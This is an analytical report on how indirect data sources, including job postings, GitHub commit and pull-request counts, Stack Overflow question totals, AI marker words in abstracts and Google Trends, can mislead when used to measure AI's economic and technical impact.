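The American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finds a gap for young workers too. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that young people lost 19% of the exposed jobs.

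Earlier versions of the study led with declines of 13% and then 16%. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 19%, because they came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm, and the 19% comes from a simpler comparison. By that simpler comparison, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because more of them left. Postings are therefore a sensible place, in principle, to look for displacement, because employers don't advertise jobs that AI takes over in this way. But hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure, so a drop in postings for exposed jobs also reflects a large general slowdown.

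Researchers dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, and they report that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT. But they argue that the later decline was not just a return to normal, because by November 2022 the exposed occupations were already back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others.

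Education is harder to control for. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A general slump in graduate hiring would produce this pattern, but AI would too if it mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

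Remote work is the other main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in early-career hiring. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of 243 million hires and 407 million postings in four English-speaking countries. AI exposure and remote work each predict a fall in early-career hiring when analysed alone, but the AI effect largely disappears when both are in the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, and the 18-point gap shrank only to 15. Lambert and Schindler measured hires while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured headcount, which may explain some of the disagreement. AI exposure and remote work also overlap, so any estimate of their separate effects is unstable. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*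 (2026), which reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for French office jobs, notes that the more people do a job remotely, the easier it is to automate.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline in young people's employment is that the decline depends on how people use AI. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. The effect also faded steadily with age. A slump in graduate hiring or in remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. This makes some AI effect fairly likely but doesn't establish its size, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

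### Canada and the jobs that AI barely touches

Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion from its labour force surveys. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives these hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29:

| | Six months before November 2022 | Six months before August 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | −0.7 |
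| Jobs where AI could more easily replace people | 3.2% | 3.0% | −0.2 |

The first row weakens the explanation that the second row suggests on its own, that AI is closing off entry-level work. Hiring also fell in jobs that AI barely touches, so something other than AI must have cut it there, and the same thing probably cut hiring in exposed jobs. If the rate for exposed jobs had also fallen by 0.7 points, it would now be 2.5%. It is 3.0%, so it fell less than the rate for the other jobs, and by this comparison there is no AI effect left to explain.

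This doesn't rule out an AI effect. The comparison works only if the two kinds of job would otherwise have moved together, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions American tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as other factors. Any of these could have hurt less exposed jobs more and so hidden some damage from AI. The wide age range could also hide it. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) finds that the weakness in Canada's youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, so a group aged 15 to 29 could show a slump in low-exposure jobs even if graduates in exposed jobs were also struggling.

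Another Canadian measure suggests an effect from AI. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find work, relative to those from less exposed occupations. This measure tracks people looking for jobs, whereas Statistics Canada's rates describe the jobs that employers fill.

The choice of starting date matters a lot for coding-intensive jobs. Their hiring rate fell by about a quarter over the same period, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had already halved before ChatGPT existed, from above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Leaving out that earlier drop makes it easy to blame AI for the decline. Mehdi suggests that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then adjusted.

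### Checks before citing a postings trend

- Recompute the trend using only the job boards and employers that appear throughout the period. This removes jumps in coverage, but it also leaves out new and failed firms. In the ADP data, firms present throughout grew faster than the rest.
- Tag the whole period with the oldest skill list and again with the newest. If the trends differ, quote both.
- Read a random 200 of the postings that mention AI from the first year and 200 from the last, and count how many are for AI work.
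- Find out whether the series counts new or open postings. If it counts open ones, check how long they stay up.
- Divide official hires by postings for the same occupations. If the ratio has changed, use the hires.
- Put the least exposed occupations on the same chart, and start it before 2020.
- Split the exposed occupations by how much of the work people can do from home, and see whether the trend survives in jobs that require them to be on site.
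- Before calling a fall displacement, look up how many people left their jobs. If departures fell as much as hires, employment hasn't shrunk.

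## Reading GitHub activity

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and collaborate on it. Unlike job postings, which describe work that employers want done, it records work already under way. Every action there leaves a dated trace, and people have long used these traces to estimate how much software the world produces.

| Trace | What it is | What it once suggested |
|---|---|---|
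| Commit | A saved set of changes to a project's code | Someone had finished a small piece of work |
| Push | An upload of commits to GitHub | Someone was working on the project that day |
| Pull request | A proposal to add changes to a project, which its maintainers can merge or turn down | Someone had work ready for others to check |
| Star | A click that bookmarks a project | Someone found the project interesting |
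| Release | A version that a project publishes for people to use | The project had produced something usable |

Commits and pushes mostly reflected effort, stars reflected interest, and releases came closest to measuring output. A merged pull request fell between effort and output, because a second person had usually decided the change was worth including.

These readings made sense while people wrote nearly all the code. GitHub's *Still Committing Like Crazy* lists 82,141 pushes and 210,362 commits for one Thursday in 2011, and the company took the growth in pushes as a sign that its users were busier. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) explains that the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, still includes commits per working-age person in its ranking of countries by innovation. But much of the activity now comes from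 AI coding agents, programs that follow an instruction by writing, running and correcting code on their own.

### A jump between August and September

In spring 2026 GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, said the platform was receiving 1.4 billion commits a month, according to Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*. By 20 August the figure was 2.9 billion, according to Campbell's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026). GitHub's *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (2026) gives 7.38 billion for September, more than five times the count for September 2025.

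If these figures all count the same thing, commits more than doubled in the last month alone. They probably don't. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), allows a check, because it puts the total for the year to 30 September at 34.3 billion commits, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Suppose the monthly count never fell during that year. Then none of the seven months to April exceeded 1.4 billion, and none of the four months from May to August exceeded 2.9 billion. The year's total could be at most

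7 × 1.4 + 4 × 2.9 + 7.4 = 28.8 billion

which is 5.5 billion short. The figure that GitHub gave in August may really describe July, but even if August was as busy as September, the ceiling rises only to 33.3 billion.

The comparison with the previous year supports the same conclusion. If 7.38 billion is more than five times the count for September 2025, that count was somewhat under 1.5 billion. Commits would then have hardly grown in the seven months to April, when the count was 1.4 billion, although Fedorov described agents' work as accelerating sharply from mid-December.

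So the spring and summer figures probably leave out something that the September figure includes, though the arithmetic behind this inference doesn't show what. The annual totals are a safer guide to growth because both come from the same report. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives them as 12.9 billion and 34.3 billion, a 2.7-fold rise.

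### Three totals for 2025

A post by GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, that circulated in April compared 1 billion commits in all of 2025 with 275 million a week in 2026, a pace of 14 billion a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Daring Fireball reported the comparison under the headline *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026).

The 1 billion appears to come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), which reports 986 million commits. The same report lists an average of 82.19 million pushes a month, which also adds up to 986 million over a year. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* calls this number "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text. *Octoverse* covers only public projects unless it notes otherwise. Daigle therefore seems to have compared commits across the whole platform with pushes to public projects.

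| Total for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.99 billion | Year to August; apparently pushes, to public projects, without the bots GitHub could identify |
| About 5 billion | Commits sent and received by public projects, without automated activity that Xu and colleagues class as non-productive |
| 12.9 billion | Year to September; commits to public and private projects |

A pace of 14 billion is about a tenth higher than 12.9 billion. The true increase may be larger, because the April count could follow yet another rule. Anyone relying on only one company's announcements should at least check that the old and new figures use the same unit, length of period and set of projects.

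### How finely agents divide their work

Even a perfectly consistent count would be hard to interpret now. The number of acts per person in the product formula used to have a natural limit, because a programmer can finish only so much in a day. With agents, the count depends on the number of developers, how many agents they run, and how many commits each agent makes for a given piece of work.

Suppose ten developers complete 200 tasks a month by hand. A year later they do 100 by hand and give another 200 to agents, which save their work far more often.

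| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by hand, at 5 commits each | 200 | 100 |
| Tasks done by agents, at 25 commits each | 0 | 200 |
| All tasks | 200 | 300 |
| All commits | 1,000 | 5,500 |

The team does 50% more work, but its commits rise 5.5-fold. If it then tells the agents to combine each task's commits into one before pushing, a common practice called squashing, the count drops to 700 for the same 300 tasks, which is fewer than before the agents arrived. A change in one setting can therefore affect the commit count more than a real change in output does.

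GitHub's engineers describe this habit of frequent saving. "An agent in a tight loop commits or checkpoints after nearly every action," Brian Celenza wrote, as quoted in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026). The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is an extreme case. *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* (Rickard) puts it at 695 commits an hour for two weeks. At that rate day and night, the rewrite would have produced over 230,000 commits, more than all of GitHub received on that Thursday in 2011.

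Among projects created during the past year, those with a configuration file for an agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Some of that gap must come from who adds such a file, since a company's main product is much more likely to have one than a student's abandoned homework. GitHub describes the gap as a correlation, not proof of cause.

新智元's *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026) recounts an August argument on the forum Hacker News about whether pushes are a better measure than commits. One user objected that commit counts are padded, since GitHub has to process only pushes. Another replied that a push with 100 commits uses more resources than a push with one. Both were talking about the load on GitHub's computers. Switching to pushes changes little for anyone interested in the amount of software. Agents both save and upload their work in small pieces,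 and monthly pushes rose 4.9-fold in a year, from 0.69 to 3.35 billion, almost as fast as commits.

### Who starts the pull requests

Pull requests should be less affected by this, since one pull request can contain any number of commits. GitHub also directly reports the share of pull requests that agents first drafted, which rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. The number of these agent-drafted pull requests reached 110 million in September, about six times the March figure.

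These figures also give a rough count of pull requests with no detected agent. In March, about 18 million pull requests (a sixth of 110 million) had a detected agent. They made up 17% of the total, so the total was roughly 108 million, of which 90 million had no detected agent. In September the total was at most 275 million, leaving up to 165 million with no detected agent. That group may have grown by as much as 80% in six months.

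Perhaps people did open that many more pull requests, with AI helping in ways that don't count as starting the draft. But GitHub can count only the agents it detects, and Rojas notes that the company treats its figure as a minimum. If people opened no more pull requests in September than in March, agents started about 185 million of the 275 million, or two-thirds. The true share in September could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 67%. The trend is even less certain, because the share would also rise if GitHub got better at recognising agents during those months.

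### Activity compared with releases

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compares programmers' activity with the software that reaches users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

At the top of that range, activity was 2.8 times its earlier level and releases were 1.3 times theirs, so each release involved about 2.2 times as much recorded activity. Programmers could be dividing their work into smaller steps, which wouldn't imply any waste. Agents could also be writing code faster than people can review and test it, in which case some of the missing releases would arrive later. Or each release might contain more. The flat downloads are some evidence against this last explanation, because better software should attract more users, but people don't need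 twice as many apps just because programmers can make them. Whatever the mix of reasons, the 180% increase in activity would be a very inaccurate estimate of the growth in useful software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted (undid) didn't rise. This is decent evidence that the developers weren't just shipping broken code, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much software. A developer under orders to double output can split one change into two pull requests without affecting the share reverted. If managers judged output by pull requests, Goodhart's law would predict some splitting. Comparing the size and purpose of the changes before and after the order would show how much took place.

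Human attention doesn't seem to have kept up. According to the 2025 *Octoverse* figures, developers opened about 18% more pull requests and issues (reports of bugs or requests for features) than a year earlier, but comments on them rose by only 0.35%, so the number of comments per item fell by about 15%. Some changes may have become too routine to discuss, or reviewers may have been looking at them less closely. The number of comments per item was a reasonable gauge of human involvement in 2025, but it will also become less reliable as agents write more of the review comments.

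### What activity still tracks

The growth in traffic is real. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that GitHub had to add 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage in 2026. GitHub's automated testing service ran four times as often in September as a year before. This computing and the agents cost money, so a company is unlikely to keep thousands of agents running for long if it gets nothing from them, although it may overpay for a while.

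The number of merged pull requests rose almost fourfold over the year, which is also hard to explain by frequent saving alone. About 87% of the pull requests started by agents changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so agents are not simply splitting their work into tiny pull requests. Projects can set rules that accept some changes automatically, so a merge does not always reflect a human judgement. But most maintainers have little reason to accept large numbers of useless changes into software they have to keep working.

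GitHub activity is therefore good evidence of adoption, meaning how much programming people hand over to agents. It probably shows the direction of change in output correctly, but not the size. It is weaker evidence of capability, because activity can rise when agents get cheaper, even if they don't get better. GitHub says agents' pull requests picked up around June. It mentions better models, better tools and more use of agents on remote computers, but doesn't attribute the rise to any one of them.

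### Bought stars

Stars are free to give, and a project with thousands of them looks trustworthy to users and investors, so people sell them. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues searched public records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave a star and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

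*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* found some six million suspicious stars, with a steep rise in 2024. Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software, but AI projects were among the main buyers of the rest. Bought stars helped a project attract genuine ones for less than two months and harmed it in the longer run.

Both patterns have exceptions. A lecturer who asks a class to star a project produces a burst that looks bought, while a careful seller can give accounts a believable history and spread their stars over months. Six million is thus an estimate of the bought stars that are poorly disguised. This matters for AI because the 2025 *Octoverse* report describes AI projects less than a year old collecting stars at a rate that earlier projects took a decade to reach. Some of that enthusiasm is surely real, but we can't tell how much from stars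 alone.

Checking for fake stars may become harder because GitHub has introduced a service for star histories that shows the trend without identifying who gave the stars. This protects users' privacy, but an analyst who has only the trend can't look for either pattern. The next best test is whether a jump in stars comes with more downloads, bug reports and outside contributors, which are harder to fake in convincing proportions.

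### Signatures and classifiers

Analysts have two main methods for separating agents' code from people's. The simpler one is to look for signatures. Some agents work from their own accounts, and others add a line to each commit naming themselves as co-author. A signature is rarely wrong when present, but developers can turn it off, and code that someone copies from a chatbot never has one. If a popular agent starts signing its work by default, the measured share of AI code jumps even if nobody has changed how they program.

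Classifiers, models trained to recognise AI-written code by its style, can also find it when it is unsigned. Daniotti and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one on Python functions, short units of code that each do one job. They estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed to GitHub.

A classifier makes two kinds of error, so the share it flags isn't the true share:

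share flagged = (true share × detection rate) + (human share × false alarm rate)

Suppose AI writes 40% of the code, and the classifier catches 90% of that while wrongly flagging 5% of human code. It flags 0.36 + 0.03 = 39% of all code, which is close to the truth. Two years later AI writes 60%, but newer models have a different style and the classifier catches only 60% of their code. Now it flags 0.36 + 0.02 = 38%. The measured share has fallen slightly, while the real share has risen by half.

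An analyst who knew the classifier's detection rate and false alarm rate could calculate the true share of AI-written code. The detection rate is easy to update, since anyone can ask the latest models for code and test the classifier on it. The false alarm rate is harder to update because that requires recent code known to be human-written. Code from before 2021 can safely be assumed to be human-written, but it may not represent how people write now, since programmers who read AI-written code all day may have begun to write like it.

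### The view from outside

Most independent research on GitHub relies on its public event feed, which a project called GH Archive has been saving since 2011. In October 2025 GitHub shortened the records in this feed. Push records used to list and count the commits in each push, but now they identify only the state of the code before and after it. An analyst whose program still relied on those counts would have seen public commits appear to vanish overnight. Looking up each push separately would recover the counts, but GitHub limits how many requests a user can make, so this isn't practical for the whole site.

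The feed also leaves out private projects, which received 81.5% of all contributions in the year to August 2025. The number of private projects grew by 33% in that year, compared with 19% for public ones. GitHub's Innovation Graph, a free set of quarterly statistics by country, also covers only public activity, according to its *Methodology*. If companies adopt agents faster than hobbyists do, public data will understate the change, and there is no way to check this from public data alone.

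GitHub filters bots out of some of its statistics by account label and behaviour. This works well for older tools such as Dependabot, which opened 40 million pull requests in 2025 to update outdated software components. An agent that works through its owner's account is much harder to filter out. As more agents work this way, statistics meant to cover people will include more and more activity by software.

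### Code counts from inside Anthropic

AI companies publish similar figures about themselves. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites two from an Anthropic securities filing: Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

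A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the counts are probably sound. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code throughout the quarter, people wrote the other 10%, which is 4.5 times as much per engineer as in 2024. That would be odd at a company whose engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing code. Claude's share would have to be at least about 98% for engineers to have written no more code each than in 2024. "Over 90%" allows for that, but it is also possible that AI wrote some of the code credited to people.

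The 45-fold rise is in the amount of code, which can differ greatly between equally useful pieces of software. An agent may write 200 lines where an experienced programmer would need only five to reuse an existing component, and a good month's work sometimes means deleting code. When code takes little effort to write, it also becomes worthwhile to write programs for a single experiment and throw them away. These programs have some value, but much less per line than the code a company keeps. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. That estimate is uncertain and depends on more than programming, but it gives an idea of how much faster code can grow than the progress it supports.

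Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Since this is a share, it doesn't grow just because everyone produces more. But it depends on how the company weights each piece of work. If every agent session counts equally, a hundred small jobs outweigh one long project that a person led.

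The ratings behind the estimate came from Anthropic's own models. If the company used a newer model to rate August's work than it used for February's, some of the rise could come from the newer model giving higher ratings to similar work. Re-rating the February work with the August model would measure this effect. Outside researchers could also grade a random sample, without knowing the month or the model's rating, to test whether "led" means what readers would expect.

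## Reading online discussion and search interest

Posts and searches about AI mostly record what has caught people's attention, whereas GitHub records work that a person or an agent has done. Posts can also give a rough idea of sentiment (whether the people posting sound pleased or worried) and of use, when people describe what they do with a chatbot.

Online discussion and search interest do not directly measure capability. An embarrassing mistake can produce the same burst of posts and searches as a breakthrough. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, recall one such mistake, when Google's AI search advised users to eat rocks and to glue cheese onto pizza. Sentiment also depends on expectations, so people may complain more about a better model if they now expect more of it.

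### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Questions about a new technology used to be a reasonable sign that programmers were taking it up. This no longer holds for AI, because programmers can now ask a chatbot instead, so using the technology removes the posts that an analyst might use to track it.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals:

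| Year | New questions | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

The decline began well before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The annual number of questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, programmers would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. Something new must have sped up the decline, but these totals don't show what it was.

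Even this simple count depends on when someone takes it. The site's public query tool leaves out deleted questions, so the count for a past month shrinks as moderators and users delete more of its questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, but the August 2026 data behind the table give 17,938, about 30% fewer. Deletion probably explains much of that gap. Comparing an old month with a new one tends to understate the decline, since the old month has had longer to lose questions.

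Treating an unfinished month as a full one is a cruder error. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly volume at about 300 questions. The full count for January was 2,910, or 94 a day, so the 300 probably covered only about three days. Poleg avoids this error in *Questions Humans Still Ask* by requesting counts only for complete months.

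### How much of the decline chatbots caused

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) is the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of ChatGPT. It compares Stack Overflow with its Russian version, a similar Chinese site and two mathematics sites. ChatGPT should have affected these sites less because it was officially unavailable in Russia and China and was then poor at advanced mathematics. The paper's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow over the same weeks.

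Weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by a third in six months, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Relative to the comparison sites, the drop was about 25%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider the 25% figure a lower bound, because some people on those sites used ChatGPT too.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, list five published estimates for various sites, ranging from that 25% fall to no fall or a rise. They suspect that some of these effects are trends that began before ChatGPT. In their own test, they compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects like law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities whose posts a chatbot can't easily replace. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and the data rule out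 a fall of more than 3.4%.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates on which nothing relevant had happened, and often found "effects" as large as the published ones. In communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts were already falling by about 18% a year at the earlier dates. They also fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, a result that chance would rarely produce. Anyone who wants to attribute a change in a trace to AI can run this check if the series goes back far enough.

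The Reddit result doesn't refute the Stack Overflow one. Chatbots may have replaced programming help sooner than legal advice, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did check whether their sites were already diverging. Ibrahim and Zaki make a fairer objection when they point out that anything affecting Stack Overflow alone would still be counted in the 25%.

Moderation is the most popular candidate. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile treatment by moderators, and PPC Land cites a study in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as being closed or getting no reply. That hostility was years old by 2022, so on its own it can explain a slow decline but not a sudden break. It may still have made the break larger, because it gave people a reason to leave once chatbots became an alternative. Poleg also mentions the moderators' strike of 2023, but it began in June, after the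 data used by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues end, so it can't explain their result. Chatbots are the most likely main cause of the collapse, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of it they caused after the first six months.

### A different kind of question

The questions that remain tend to be harder than the old ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

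The number of advanced questions has collapsed along with the number of basic ones, so Han and colleagues' conclusion that more complex knowledge persists is true only of its share of questions. If the Python percentages hold for the whole site, programmers asked about 16,700 advanced questions in an average month of 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025, a fall of almost 90%. Basic questions fell by more than 99%. Programmers mostly stopped asking easy questions in public, which an analyst who looked only at shares could mistake for programmers taking on harder problems.

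The question count is also now so low that it can barely fall further, however much chatbots improve, so it has reached the end of its useful range, like a saturated benchmark. Small changes now produce large percentage swings, such as the 34% rise between June and July 2026, which was only 366 questions. Even when the count was most informative, it reflected what programmers would trust a chatbot with, which depends on price, habit and publicity as well as capability.

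### Counting "delve"

Other researchers have turned AI's effect on text into an indicator. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve", so a sudden rise in those words can show how much text chatbots have written or edited. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of excess deaths. They extended each word's trend from before ChatGPT and compared it with the word's later frequency. In 2024, the share of biomedical abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If chatbots caused the whole excess, they wrote or edited at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining many words raised this lower bound to 13.5%.

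Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, take the method further. Let q be the share of texts that contain a word, h the share that would contain it if people wrote everything, m the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and β the share of texts that are AI-assisted. Then

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m

which rearranges to

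β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. So β is at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If only three-quarters of AI-assisted abstracts contain "these", β is 0.17 / 0.42, or 40%.

To get m close to 1, Holzwarth and colleagues use large sets of words, so that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. They treat the resulting lower bound as an estimate, which is 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. A paper counts even if a chatbot only polished a few paragraphs.

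The weak point is h, which comes from extending the 2018–2022 trend by three years. If people have picked up "these" from reading chatbots' prose and would now use it in 40% of abstracts, the bound falls from 25% to 17%. Writing also changes for other reasons. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They found that words started getting longer in about 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected the papers.

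### Words that come and go

Marker words also lose their meaning quickly. Kosch and colleagues found these rates per 10,000 words:

| Word | Before ChatGPT | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Someone who tracked only "delve" would think that AI writing had appeared and disappeared within two years. Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at more than double their old rate in 2026.

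One explanation is that writers were embarrassed to use words associated with ChatGPT. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and similar words became less common in the abstracts of preprints (papers posted before publication) from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked those words to ChatGPT. Use of less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept rising. Other researchers attributed the fall to a new model, GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it in May, after the fall had begun. The timing favours Geng and Trotta's explanation, at least for the first drop. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, in which writers avoid a word because others treat it as evidence of ChatGPT use.

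Later changes look more like an effect of new models. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) compared 1,437 Korean abstracts that five AI models wrote for the study with almost 400,000 real ones. A model from late 2024 tended to use the words that had peaked in real abstracts that year, and the set of overused words then changed in step with newer models. A word list frozen in 2024 would therefore miss much of the AI writing of 2026, even if no author had ever heard of marker words.

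Lee also shows how much the result depends on the formula. These are three estimates of AI-assisted writing in the same Korean abstracts:

| Method | 2025 | 2026 (to August) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from single words | 10.5% | 16.1% |
| Lower bound from a set of words | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Method of Holzwarth and colleagues | 41.9% | 72.1% |

The three methods give levels that differ more than fourfold, but all put growth between 50% and 75%. Marker words are therefore better evidence of roughly how fast AI-assisted writing is spreading than of how much there is. Analysts have to update their choice of words as models change and test the method on text from the years before ChatGPT, for which the estimate should be close to zero. Punctuation is also an imperfect marker. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that use of the em dash roughly tripled in the discussion sections of medical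 preprints, but notes that some chatbot users delete it.

### Machine-written posts and accounts

If chatbots write posts, a discussion count can hold steady while people leave. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this on Reddit with software that scores how machine-like a text is. They compared how average scores changed in the advice and hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25, rather than labeling individual posts. This comparison cancels any constant bias in the detector.

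The advice communities' average rose by 0.053 points relative to the hobby communities'. Posts the researchers generated with AI models scored 1.56 to 2.48 points higher than human posts, depending on the model. Dividing 0.053 by those figures suggests that the share of machine-written posts rose 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities. Hiding even the smallest decline that earlier work had reported for Reddit would have taken about 5.1 percentage points. But for three of the four models, the margin of error extends past 5.1, so this is reasonable evidence, not proof, that machine-written posts didn't hide such a decline. The comparison also can't show the total share of machine-written posts, because a rise shared by both groups cancels out.

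Replies are harder to judge. For three of the four models, the detector scored a random AI-written comment above a random human one only 55% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second detector did better but still did poorly on two of them. So the finding that machine-written comments had not increased more in the advice communities is weak evidence about newer models.

Filtering out suspicious accounts can introduce new errors. If an analyst drops every account that posts more than 50 times a day and ordinary users become more active, the filter removes more real people. Dropping the most active 5% instead removes the same share whether bots make up 1% of accounts or 20%. Takahashi, Yoshida and Yasuda (2026), in *Temporal Portability of Numeric User Metadata on Twitter*, tested such rules on about 10 million Japanese-language accounts per quarter. Updating the limit kept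 the selected share nearly constant, but the set of selected accounts changed increasingly over time.

### Losing access to the data

Takahashi and colleagues used a 1% sample of all tweets, which ends in September 2022. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data the following year. Researchers can still study the old tweets, but those can't show how people discuss today's AI.

Reddit raised the price of automated access in 2023, and many communities restricted posting in protest. That summer, posts in advice communities rose by about 40% relative to those in hobby communities, although nothing suggests that people needed more advice. Ibrahim and Zaki got their counts from Arctic Shift, an independent archive of Reddit. If such an archive closes or misses posts, outsiders may have no second source to check it against.

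Stack Overflow appears in so many studies partly because anyone can still count its questions. Ease of access is a poor reason to choose a platform, because analysts who rely on it will learn most about the platforms whose data happen to be open.

### Search interest

Google Trends doesn't report how many people search for a term. It takes the term's share of all searches in a given place and period and scales the result so that the highest value is 100:

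index = 100 × share in this period / highest share in the chosen range

Suppose 1,000 of a million searches in January are for "chatbot", and 1,500 of two million in February. Searches for the word have risen by half, but their share of all searches has fallen from 0.1% to 0.075%, so an index that sets the highest share to 100 drops from 100 to 75. If the share rises to 0.2% in March, a new download gives 50 for January and 37.5 for February. An analyst who joins an old download to a new one without rescaling creates a false break in the series.

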